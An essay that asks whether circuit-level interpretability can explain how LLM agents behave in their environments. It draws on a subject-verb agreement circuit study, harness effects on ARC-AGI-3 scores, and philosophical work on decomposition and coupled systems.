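# Can internal circuits explain how an AI agent behaves in its environment?

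## What circuit explanations are, and what is asked of them for agents

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts and operations produce its outputs. It developed through work on networks that take one input and return one output, such as image classifiers and language models completing a sentence. Developers now also build language models into agents, which carry out long tasks by repeatedly acting and observing the results, and researchers have begun to ask whether the same methods can explain what agents do. Some doubt it on practical grounds. Others, mostly in ecological psychology and the dynamical study of behaviour, hold that an agent's behaviour is a property of the agent and its environment together, so no inventory of internal parts could fully explain it.

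A neural network turns numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for pieces of text, into a prediction by passing them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with each input. A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention heads with MLP layers. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each position separately. No person writes the weights, and an engineer who inspects millions of them one by one learns very little about why the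 network produced a particular output.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

The field's two basic terms, feature and circuit, come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, that stands for something a human can name. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weights connecting them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The essay's best example was a family of curve detectors in the network InceptionV1. Each unit fires for curves at one orientation, and together the units cover every orientation. The weights show how the network builds them from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. When the researchers set weights by hand based on this understanding, the artificial units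 closely mimicked the real ones. *Zoom In* still presented its general claims about features and circuits as speculative, and reported that researchers disagreed about whether meaningful features exist.

Individual neurons are awkward units for explaining a circuit because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the link between them is effectively 25 connections that an analyst can't consider separately. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

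Researchers train sparse autoencoders to undo the packing. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Their autoencoders rewrite an activation vector x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed feature direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the present input, b is a constant, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to capture. Training penalises a large ε and a large sum of the f values, so that only a few features are active at once. The dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the vector had entries. Even so, the uninterpreted remainder ε accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations.

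The literature uses "feature" in two senses that are easy to confuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, the direction or neuron inside the model, and its content, the thing outside the model that it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit consists of vehicles, which are labeled by their content.

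A probe takes less work than a circuit explanation. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the activations carry this information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also stress this limit in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they note that a probe finds a correlation.

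Researchers intervene on a model's internal activations to find which ones cause its output. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and see which of them change the output. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". They run the model on the plural prompt and save the activation of one neuron. Then they run it on the singular prompt, overwrite that neuron with the saved value, and let the rest of the computation proceed. Their metric, m, is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The neuron's indirect effect is m with the patch minus m without it, and a large value means the neuron strongly influences the verb. A related intervention, mean ablation, replaces a component's activation with its average over many inputs, which removes the information it carried about the current input.

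### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement is a good test because the noun nearest the verb may not be its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must match "keys" rather than "cabinet". Any mechanism for this must detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the verb's position, and make the matching verb form more likely there.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced these operations in pythia-1b, a 16-layer language model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. They wrote minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and ranked neurons with an attribution method that multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the verb preference. They used the ranking only to pick candidates, which they then tested by intervention.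 They added a few neurons found by other methods and removed any that made no difference, which left 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond strongly to plural nouns at the subject position. The attention head, in layer 13, moves that signal to the prediction position, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb, some favoring the correct form and some the incorrect one.

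How much of the behaviour does this circuit account for? Yao and colleagues measure the model's preference with an agreement gap G, the average log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. On the intact model G is 3.48, which (if the logarithms are natural) makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Mean ablation of the circuit brings G down to 0.76, or about two to one. The circuit's necessity is the share of the gap that disappears:

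(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 78%

For sufficiency they patched in the circuit's activations from the opposite sentence of each pair. If the circuit carried everything, G would swing all the way from 3.48 to −3.48. It swung to −2.29:

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 83%

Patching the same head along with every neuron in the layers and positions under study, about 6,000 times as many neurons, gives only 88%. The circuit also works on sentences unlike those the researchers used to find it. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity is 73% and its sufficiency is 82%, though it fails when an adverb follows the template.

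This is about as good as circuit explanations get, but it has limits. Yao and colleagues do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal. They made judgement calls in constructing it and have no general procedure for repeating the work on another task. It is also unsettled which units a circuit should be made of. In the smaller Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 autoencoder features to account for most of the model's performance on agreement, while accounting for half of it took some 1,500 neurons. The 18 neurons in pythia-1b suggest that raw neurons can sometimes work nearly as well as features.

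### What changes when the network acts

An agreement prompt ends once the model has produced its verb, but an agent keeps acting, and what it does at one step affects what it receives at the next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for language-model agents. The system turns an observation into tokens, combines them with a memory of earlier steps and selects an action. The environment then carries out the action, changes state and returns a new observation. Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a particular used car on a dealer's website. The agent receives a list of the links on the page and clicks one. The next page depends on that click and on what the dealer put behind the link, which is not recorded in the agent's weights.

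The policy is the rule, fixed by the model's weights, that gives the probability of each action for each history of observations and actions. The trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions that the agent and environment produce together, so its probability depends on both. The harness is the software that supplies the model's context, memory and tools and carries out its actions. A developer can change the harness without changing the weights, for example by cutting old pages from the memory. The model will then receive different inputs and may act differently.

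Each step of a trajectory is an ordinary run of the network, so researchers can patch activations in it. Comparing runs is harder. Patching relies on two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, like "key" and "keys", but two web pages differ in hundreds of respects. Even if a researcher changes only one thing at the first step, the agent may click another link, and the two runs will then have different pages and histories and no longer be a matched pair. Aghzal and colleagues describe this as a failure of stationarity, because the distribution of inputs shifts with every action. They also question whether a small set of components at one step will usually account for an agent's decision, since commitment to a plan may build up gradually over many steps. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text may also lack features for tracking a goal or selecting a tool, which matter mainly when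 a model acts.

According to Aghzal and colleagues, most of the field's successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and existing work on sequential decisions has been limited to toy environments or static settings. Sharkey and colleagues likewise found that current work mostly covers a single time step.

Expectations exceed this record. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, devotes a chapter to mechanistic interpretability for agents and teaches sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and activation patching as ways to identify the internal algorithms behind a model's behaviour. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) aims to find the internal factors that led an agent to a particular action, whether or not the action was a mistake. It uses "internal" more loosely, since its procedure traces an action to particular sentences in the text the agent had available rather than to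 neurons.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Describing, predicting and explaining behaviour are different tasks, and a method can do well at one and badly at another. Describing behaviour means reporting a regularity in it, for instance that pythia-1b gets both sentences of a minimal pair right 94.8% of the time. Predicting behaviour means stating in advance what the system will do on an untried input, and Sharkey and colleagues count prediction in unseen situations among the goals of mechanistic interpretability. Explaining behaviour, in the sense that gives the field its name, requires a mechanism. Williams and colleagues use a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce the phenomenon. Someone who knows the mechanism knows where to intervene to change the outcome.

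In the agreement study, the explanation of the model's behavior changed while the description of it stayed almost the same. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, and its accuracy changed little afterwards. Two attention heads in layer 15 carried the signal early on, but by step 18,000 of 143,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important. A researcher with only the accuracy curve would have missed this change in mechanism.

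Prediction without much explanation is also common. Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe on a web agent's activations, taken just before the agent began to write an action, to predict whether the action would refer to something absent from the page. The probe reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it ranks a random faulty action above a random valid one four times in five. They call this explanation partial because a signal that an error is coming does not identify its cause. They also require more of an explanation than philosophers usually do, since they count an insight as explanatory only if it helps people both understand the agent and improve its performance.

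A circuit can also explain an agent's individual actions without predicting where they lead. For example, a complete circuit for how an agent picks one link from a list would explain each click, but it would not predict where the agent will be ten clicks later, because that depends on pages the circuit doesn't describe.

### Three claims about the limits

Doubts about circuit explanations of agents come in different strengths, and evidence for a weak one does little to support a strong one.

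The practical claim is that current internal methods miss much of what drives agents' behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues hold a similar view, but they evidently don't think the obstacle is permanent, because they propose improvements to the methods. A method would count against the claim if it identified the components behind an agent's errors and used them to predict and correct those errors over long runs in many environments.

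The relational claim is that behaviour belongs to agent and environment together, so an account of the network alone is incomplete in principle. Ecological psychologists in the tradition of James Gibson hold something like this, as do researchers such as Randall Beer who treat agent and environment as one coupled system, each changing the other. Williams and colleagues partly agree, though they defend mechanistic explanation. They argue that a part's role is clear only from what it contributes to behaviour in a larger context, and that representations work by exploiting correspondences between inner components and conditions outside. The relational claim would be in doubt if researchers could explain what an agent does in its environment from the network's internals alone.

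The non-determination claim is much stronger. It holds that lower-level facts do not determine all the relations on which behaviour depends, even if those facts include every weight, every activation and the full physical state of the surroundings. Philosophers who believe in strong emergence, the view that some properties of a whole do not follow even in principle from facts about its parts, defend a general version of this claim. Some ecological accounts of affordances (what an environment allows a particular agent to do) come close to it. It would count against this claim to show that any two set-ups with the same lower-level facts about the agent and its surroundings must also have the same relations.

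## The same network in different surroundings

If the relational claim is right and behaviour belongs to agent and environment together, changing the environment should change what an agent does even when its weights stay the same. Nobody seriously disputes that this happens, but people disagree about how much it matters and whether a good enough account of the network already covers it.

### The probability of a trajectory

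The probability of a trajectory τ is a product with one term for the policy and one for the environment at every step:

P(τ) = E(o₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The letter t counts steps, oₜ is the observation the agent receives at step t, and aₜ is the action it then takes. The history hₜ is the sequence of observations and actions from o₁ up to oₜ. The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. The policy term, π(aₜ | hₜ), is the probability that the agent takes action aₜ after that history, and it depends on the weights. The environment term, E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), is the probability that the environment then returns the observation oₜ₊₁, and it depends on such things as the layout of a maze or what a car dealer put behind a link. E(o₁) is the probability of the first observation. The probability of an outcome, such as reaching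 a goal, is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in it.

Suppose an agent walks through a maze with two junctions, one after the other, and its policy goes left with probability 0.8 at each. If the goal lies to the left and then left again, the agent reaches it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If someone moves the goal to the left and then right, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Now put the goal back at left-left, but make the floor slippery, so that each move has a 0.1 chance of coming out as its opposite. The agent can then end up on the left by choosing left and not slipping, or by choosing right and slipping:

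0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

It has to do this twice, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.74², or about 0.55. This total includes 0.0004 from runs in which the agent chose right and slipped both times.

The network's weights are the same in all three mazes, so a complete circuit for choosing left would be the same too. That circuit would explain why the agent chooses left with probability 0.8, but the agent's success rate ranges from 0.16 to 0.64 depending on the maze.

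The effect of an internal change on success also depends on the maze. Suppose a researcher changes the network so that it chooses left with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. On a dry floor, success rises from 0.64 to 0.81 if the goal is at left-left, but falls from 0.16 to 0.09 if the goal is at left-right. Someone who knew only how the network had changed could not tell whether the agent had become better or worse at finding the goal.

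### A wall follower and a list of moves

Unlike the agent at the junctions, a wall follower responds to its surroundings, but it is still simple enough to understand completely. It keeps its right side against a wall. If there is an opening on its right, it turns right and steps forward. If there is a wall on its right and the way ahead is clear, it goes straight. If the way ahead is blocked too, it turns left.

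This rule gets the follower out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. If the follower starts beside a free-standing block of walls, it circles the block forever. The rule is the same in both cases, and success depends on how the walls connect, which the follower cannot represent. It has no map or record of where it has been, though its position against the wall partly serves as a memory, as body position also does in an evolved agent described later.

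A second machine has no sensors and plays back a list of moves copied from a successful run of the wall follower. In the maze used for that run, both machines follow the same path, so an observer who saw only that maze could not tell them apart. If someone blocks a passage on that path but leaves another way out, the wall follower goes around the obstruction and the second machine drives into it.

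Opening the machines would have shown the difference straight away, because only one has a connection from a sensor to its wheels. But even a complete inspection of the wall follower can't show whether it will get out of a particular maze, because that also depends on how the walls are arranged.

Real programs can also use memorised lists of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI systems, runs a benchmark of small puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on all 25 public games. The games are deterministic, so the same moves work every time. The program has no recorded moves for the 110 private games, so its score on the public games doesn't indicate how it would do on the private ones.

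### One model under two harnesses

Two runs of one model also scored unusually far apart on ARC-AGI-3. Each game shows the agent a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline's number of moves to the agent's, with a cap for agents that beat the baseline. An agent that needs ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

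In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released that month, on the 55 games it keeps for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores on the same day, 62.7% with what it calls its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. It ran the model at six settings for how much reasoning it does before it acts:

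| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can write notes, which the harness carries forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can continue from it.

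Some weeks earlier the company had run a similar test on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells these features, but the foundation's own runs with Astra showed an effect in the same direction.

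The environment part of the formula is the same under both harnesses. The games are deterministic, so each environment term is 1 for the frame that the rules produce and 0 for any other. The harnesses differ in how much of the history reaches the network. If C(hₜ) is the text that a harness builds from the history (which here includes the model's own earlier notes and reasoning), the policy term becomes π(aₜ | C(hₜ)), and the two harnesses have different functions C. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) similarly defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the context, one carries out the action and updates the state, and one decides when to stop. It defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. By this definition, the foundation tested two agents that contained the same network.

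The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting (max), the model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so there are no error bars. Oddly, the model also did better in the Standard column with no reasoning than with a little. For these reasons, I would not put much weight on any single row. Still, the Provider Adapter harness scores higher in all six rows, by between 36 and 81 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

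It is harder to say which difference between the harnesses was responsible, because retained reasoning and compaction changed together and outsiders cannot inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's servers keep. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness differs from the conditions Astra was trained in. A network trained without retained reasoning might lose much less in that harness. The score also depends on how many moves a model takes, so it is not the share of games solved. A model could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline, or by playing some levels perfectly and failing others.

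The network also matters a great deal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so replacing Sol with Astra in the same harness raised the score by about 55 points. That is more than the 36 points Astra gained from the change of harness at maximum effort.

The effect of a harness also varies from game to game. Before the benchmark's release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, TR87, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In another, BP35, it scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained strategies that people had devised, so some of the behaviour came from those strategies rather than from the network or the game.

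### Do other comparisons find the same?

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in all. They kept the tasks, model checkpoints, context window and time limit the same when they changed the harness. They then split the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them (some harnesses suit some models better than others), and chance differences between runs. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. No harness was best for all models and tasks. The agents usually differed more in how often they gave an answer than in how good their answers were on the questions they all answered.

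In one group of these tasks, the agent had to find a fact in a patient history too long for the model's context window. Gemma4-26B-A4B averaged 0.49 on this group with one harness and 0.77 with another. On calculation tasks, it scored nearly the same with both harnesses, 0.08 and 0.09.

Liu and Han (2026) are more sceptical. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, they argue that earlier comparisons lacked an obvious control, which is to rerun the same model in the same harness and see how much changes by chance. They put seven models through three coding harnesses, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed, whether they swapped the harness or reran the same one. On a larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 percentage points.

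There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set. Many of the model's responses hit the limit on output length, and OpenCode does not continue cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the others. Both differences depend on the combination of model and harness, and neither could have been predicted from results on the other model.

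*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an even smaller average effect on a different set of coding tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. But a harness with a small average effect can still change the outcome of individual runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, and that the size of this effect depends heavily on the benchmark.

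One possible reason the harness matters so much in the puzzle games and so little in coding is that a coding agent's work stays in the repository. If the harness drops an old message, the agent can reopen the file to see what it did. A puzzle game's current frame shows where things are, but not what the agent has inferred about the rules, so a harness that discards the reasoning removes the only record of those inferences. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it fits the medical results, where the harness made a large difference on a task that depended on material outside the context window. It also fits an earlier experiment that Liu and Han describe, in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its context window was very short.

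### Notes and files as memory

Since a language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, anything it has learned about a game has to reach the next turn as text. ARC Prize recorded some of the notes that Astra wrote for itself under the Standard harness. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and which way it faces. An older kind of game-playing program would store these as variables in memory, whereas the harness keeps them as text in a file and puts that text back into the model's context.

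Part of the agent's state is therefore outside the network. Suppose a researcher stops the game between turns and changes "empty" to "carrying" in the note, without changing the weights or the game. The model may now head for the place where the player should put the object down. A circuit could explain how the network gets from the word "carrying" to that move, but not why the note contained that word, which depends on an earlier turn or, in this case, on the researcher's edit.

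Researchers can still study the network at a single turn without serious difficulty, because a note is an ordinary input. Notes may even make some experiments easier, since changing one word and leaving everything else alone gives something close to the matched pairs that activation patching needs. Longer stretches are harder to study because a mistaken note can affect every later turn. The model's earlier output then becomes a cause of its behaviour, but an analysis of any one turn treats that output as given.

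Some harnesses move much more outside the network. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes one that logs every observation, action and outcome. The agent can search this log by writing code, even when the log exceeds 100,000 lines. The foundation also tried Astra in this harness, where the model could run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a navigation program called maze_solver.py, others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw.

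The program maze_solver.py does some of the computation outside the network, where the agent's memory is also kept. If the agent takes the left-hand passage because the program returned that route, the immediate explanation is in the program and the map it received. A circuit might explain how the model came to write the program and why it ran it at that moment, but the activations would at best contain a copy of the route the program returned. The foundation therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

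### Explaining a model and explaining a system

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a distinction that covers these cases, between a language model and a language model system. The model is the neural network alone, while the system is the software that contains the model and uses it to produce something, such as a finished text or an action. A model-level explanation accounts for the probabilities the network returns. A system-level explanation accounts for the performance of the whole system, and might draw on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

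A network needs very little software to become a system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a rule that picks a token from the network's probabilities is enough. In the junction example, the network gives left a probability of 0.8. If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, the agent finds a goal at left-left 64% of the time. If the software always takes the most probable action, the agent finds that goal every time and never finds one at left-right. The same explanation of the 0.8 is correct in both cases, so we can't tell from it how the agent will behave.

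They define mechanistic interpretability as being about models only, and they acknowledge that "Though models may think, only systems behave". They expect explanations of the model to be least useful when its relation to the rest of the system is complicated. One of their examples is a system with an "extended mind", a term from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers for cases where things outside the head, such as a notebook that someone relies on, do part of the thinking. In such a system, a feature may be only a pointer to a process that takes place elsewhere. Astra's use of maze_solver.py looks like a good candidate.

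This is a smaller concession to the relational claim than it might appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the focus on models as a historical accident, and they see no reason in principle why a mechanistic explanation could not cover a whole system, with the notes, the tools and the network as its parts. Their line between model and system also differs from the line between agent and environment, since the system includes a harness but not the puzzle game or the car dealer's website. An ecological psychologist would say that even a complete explanation of the system leaves out half of what matters, because it describes everything the agent brings to the maze but not the maze itself.

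### Do the weights already contain the behaviour?

A defender of circuit explanations has a reply to all of these examples. The weights fix what the network would do after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition. A glass is fragile while it sits on a shelf, even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, Astra's weights settled in advance how it would play with its earlier reasoning in view and how it would play without it, and the choice of harness only determined which of these anyone got to see. An account of the disposition would be an account of the network alone, and it would cover every environment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not make this argument about agents, but they do state its premise. They describe a neural network as a deterministic function whose weights researchers know, so that they can compute its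 output for any input. (For a closed model like Astra, only the company can do so.)

The reply is right that a change in behaviour doesn't have to mean a change in the network. In the junction example, the policy is 0.8 in all three mazes, and only the maze differs. The reply also accounts for why examining an agent's internals can reveal more than watching it move. The wall follower and the stored list have different dispositions even in the maze where they move identically, and someone who examines their internals can learn this without building a second maze.

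The reply also helps assess the non-determination claim, that lower-level facts do not settle the relations on which behaviour depends. The network supplies all the policy terms in the formula, and together with the environment terms and the harness, these determine the probability of every trajectory. The harness results and the maze examples show that surroundings matter, but they do not suggest that any further fact is needed, so they do not support the claim.

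The network's disposition is hard to state. An ARC-AGI-3 frame has 4,096 cells, each in one of 16 colours, so there are 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible frames, or roughly 1 followed by 4,932 zeros. Nobody could list what the network would do after each of them, let alone after every history of more than one frame. The weights are a compact statement of the disposition, but researchers had them from the start and could not understand them. A useful statement has to be short, so it has to group histories together and describe what the network does with each group.

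For the wall follower, such a statement is "it keeps its right side against a wall". This is short, accurate and informative, and it mentions walls. A strict defender of internal explanation could replace it with "when the right-hand sensor reads 0, it turns right". This rule describes only the machine, and it predicts every turn of the wheels equally well once the sensor readings are known. But the rule alone is not enough to work out that the machine escapes from mazes with connected walls and circles free-standing blocks. That also requires a description of the environment, namely how walls produce sensor readings and how the readings change as the machine moves.

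Whether a circuit faithfully explains an agent also depends partly on the agent's surroundings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to a model when its intermediate steps match the model's activations over some distribution of inputs. For a model that completes sentences, the researcher chooses the distribution, as with the subject-verb pairs in the agreement study. An agent's inputs come from its own earlier actions, the harness and the environment, so the surroundings partly determine the distribution. A circuit found in runs under the Standard harness might not explain Astra's moves under the Provider Adapter harness, where the context also contains earlier reasoning. The foundation measured only behaviour, so its results don't show whether the same circuits were active under both harnesses.

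The networks of capable agents may well contain a description of the environment, as the defender could answer, and some theorems on world models, discussed later with game-playing agents, give conditions under which they must. This would help only in part, because the description is of the environments used in training. If someone moves the goal from left-left to left-right, nothing in the weights changes to reflect it. The description may also be wrong, and a researcher can discover this only by comparing it with the actual environment.

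So I think the reply works as a defence of circuit explanations of the policy, but not of explaining behaviour from the network alone. Its defenders can accept this without losing much, because they can still use circuits to explain the policy terms, describe the surroundings in the ordinary way, and combine the two. For some agents, though, there may be no quicker way to combine them than running the agent and watching (the problem of computational irreducibility, which comes up again later). Accepting this means conceding the relational claim, but not the stronger view of some dynamical theorists, who doubt that an agent's contribution can be studied separately at all.

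The formula partly supports each side on this last point. At every step the policy term and the environment term are separate factors, so a researcher can study either one while holding the other fixed. But the resulting success rate, such as the agent's 0.55 probability of finding the goal on the slippery floor, cannot be divided into shares for the policy and the floor, just as a rectangle's area cannot be divided into shares for its width and height.

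## When a system can be explained by taking it apart

The success rate on the slippery floor cannot be divided into separate contributions from the policy and the floor, but the two together explain it completely. Biologists explain organisms similarly, by finding the parts and working out what each contributes. Philosophers of biology have long disagreed about when this method works, and most of the disagreement concerns systems whose parts strongly affect one another.

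### Decomposition and localisation

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies that have guided much of the life sciences. Decomposition divides a system into parts and its behaviour into simpler operations. Localisation assigns each operation to a part. Both are heuristics that help researchers search for a mechanism but sometimes fail.

Researchers explained how mammals see edges by dividing the visual cortex into parts and the task of finding edges into steps, as Zednik recounts in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and macaques and found several types, including simple cells, which respond to light at particular places on the retina. Their work left open what these parts of the cortex did for edge detection. In 1980 David Marr and Ellen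 Hildreth showed that a system could find edges in two steps, by blurring an image and then finding where brightness changes fastest, which is where a quantity called the Laplacian changes sign. Two neighbouring simple cells with opposite responses could together detect one such change of sign, and an array of these pairs could detect an edge.

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b has the same form. Yao and colleagues assigned each step of agreement to particular neurons or to an attention head.

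A full list of parts doesn't amount to an explanation. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and roughly 7,000 connections between them, but Zednik points out that researchers can't tell from the map alone which neurons contribute to which behaviour. In klinotaxis, for example, the worm sweeps its head from side to side as it crawls towards the source of a chemical. Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery put a small neural circuit in a simulated worm and used an evolutionary algorithm to find connection strengths that made it steer properly. They also had to simulate the worm's body and surroundings, because each movement through those surroundings changes what the worm senses next. Zednik takes this as evidence that researchers can discover mechanisms by means other than decomposition and localisation.

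### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of when researchers can study a system's parts separately. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those within them. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the others affect it only in aggregate, so an average for each of them is enough to predict its behavior.

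Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, while the partitions between cubicles within a room are poor ones. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles in any one room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. One thermometer per room is enough to predict this slower change.

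Simon also expected such systems in nature because, he argued, evolution favours forms built from stable pieces. He illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have about a thousand parts, with a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part. One makes stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the current subassembly when interrupted. The other has to start the whole watch again and, by Simon's estimate, takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. This argument gives little reason to expect the same structure in a trained neural network, because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights together and doesn't depend on stable subassemblies.

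Neuroscientists often assume near-decomposability without testing for it. According to *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, studies of brain damage and much of brain imaging start from the assumption that interactions within a part are much stronger than those across its boundary.

Simon assumed that the outer wall of his building was a perfect insulator. An agent has no such wall, because it senses and acts all the time. A language-model agent comes close during a single run of the network, when its input stays fixed and nothing outside can affect the computation. Researchers can therefore study one step much as they would study a sentence completion. Over many steps, Simon's long-run condition fails. The agent's next click may depend on one word in a link, so no average over the web page would be enough to predict it.

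### Two coupled variables

A pair of equations shows what happens as coupling gets stronger. Let s be the state of an agent and e the state of its environment, each measured as a distance from its resting value:

ds/dt = −s + c·e

de/dt = −e + c·s

The first term in each equation pulls the variable back to rest, and the second is the push it receives from the other. The number c sets the strength of the coupling. Adding the equations, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

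d(s + e)/dt = (−1 + c)(s + e)

d(s − e)/dt = (−1 − c)(s − e)

Each combination is a mode of the system, a pattern that grows or shrinks at its own constant rate. The rates are −1 + c and −1 − c. If something pushes the agent to s = 1 while the environment is at rest, the agent's later state is

s(t) = ½ [exp((−1 + c)t) + exp((−1 − c)t)]

| c | Rates | s at t = 1 | s at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and −1 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
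| 0.05 | −0.95 and −1.05 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 and −1.9 | 0.527 | 0.184 |
| 1.1 | +0.1 and −2.1 | 0.614 | 1.359 |

At c = 0.05, the agent behaves almost as it would alone, so ignoring the environment causes little error. At c = 0.9, one mode decays ten times more slowly than either variable does by itself. By t = 10, the agent retains about 18% of the original push, about 4,000 times as much as it would alone. At c = 1.1, the agent's state first falls to about 0.6 and then grows without limit, even though the agent and the environment would each return to rest on its own.

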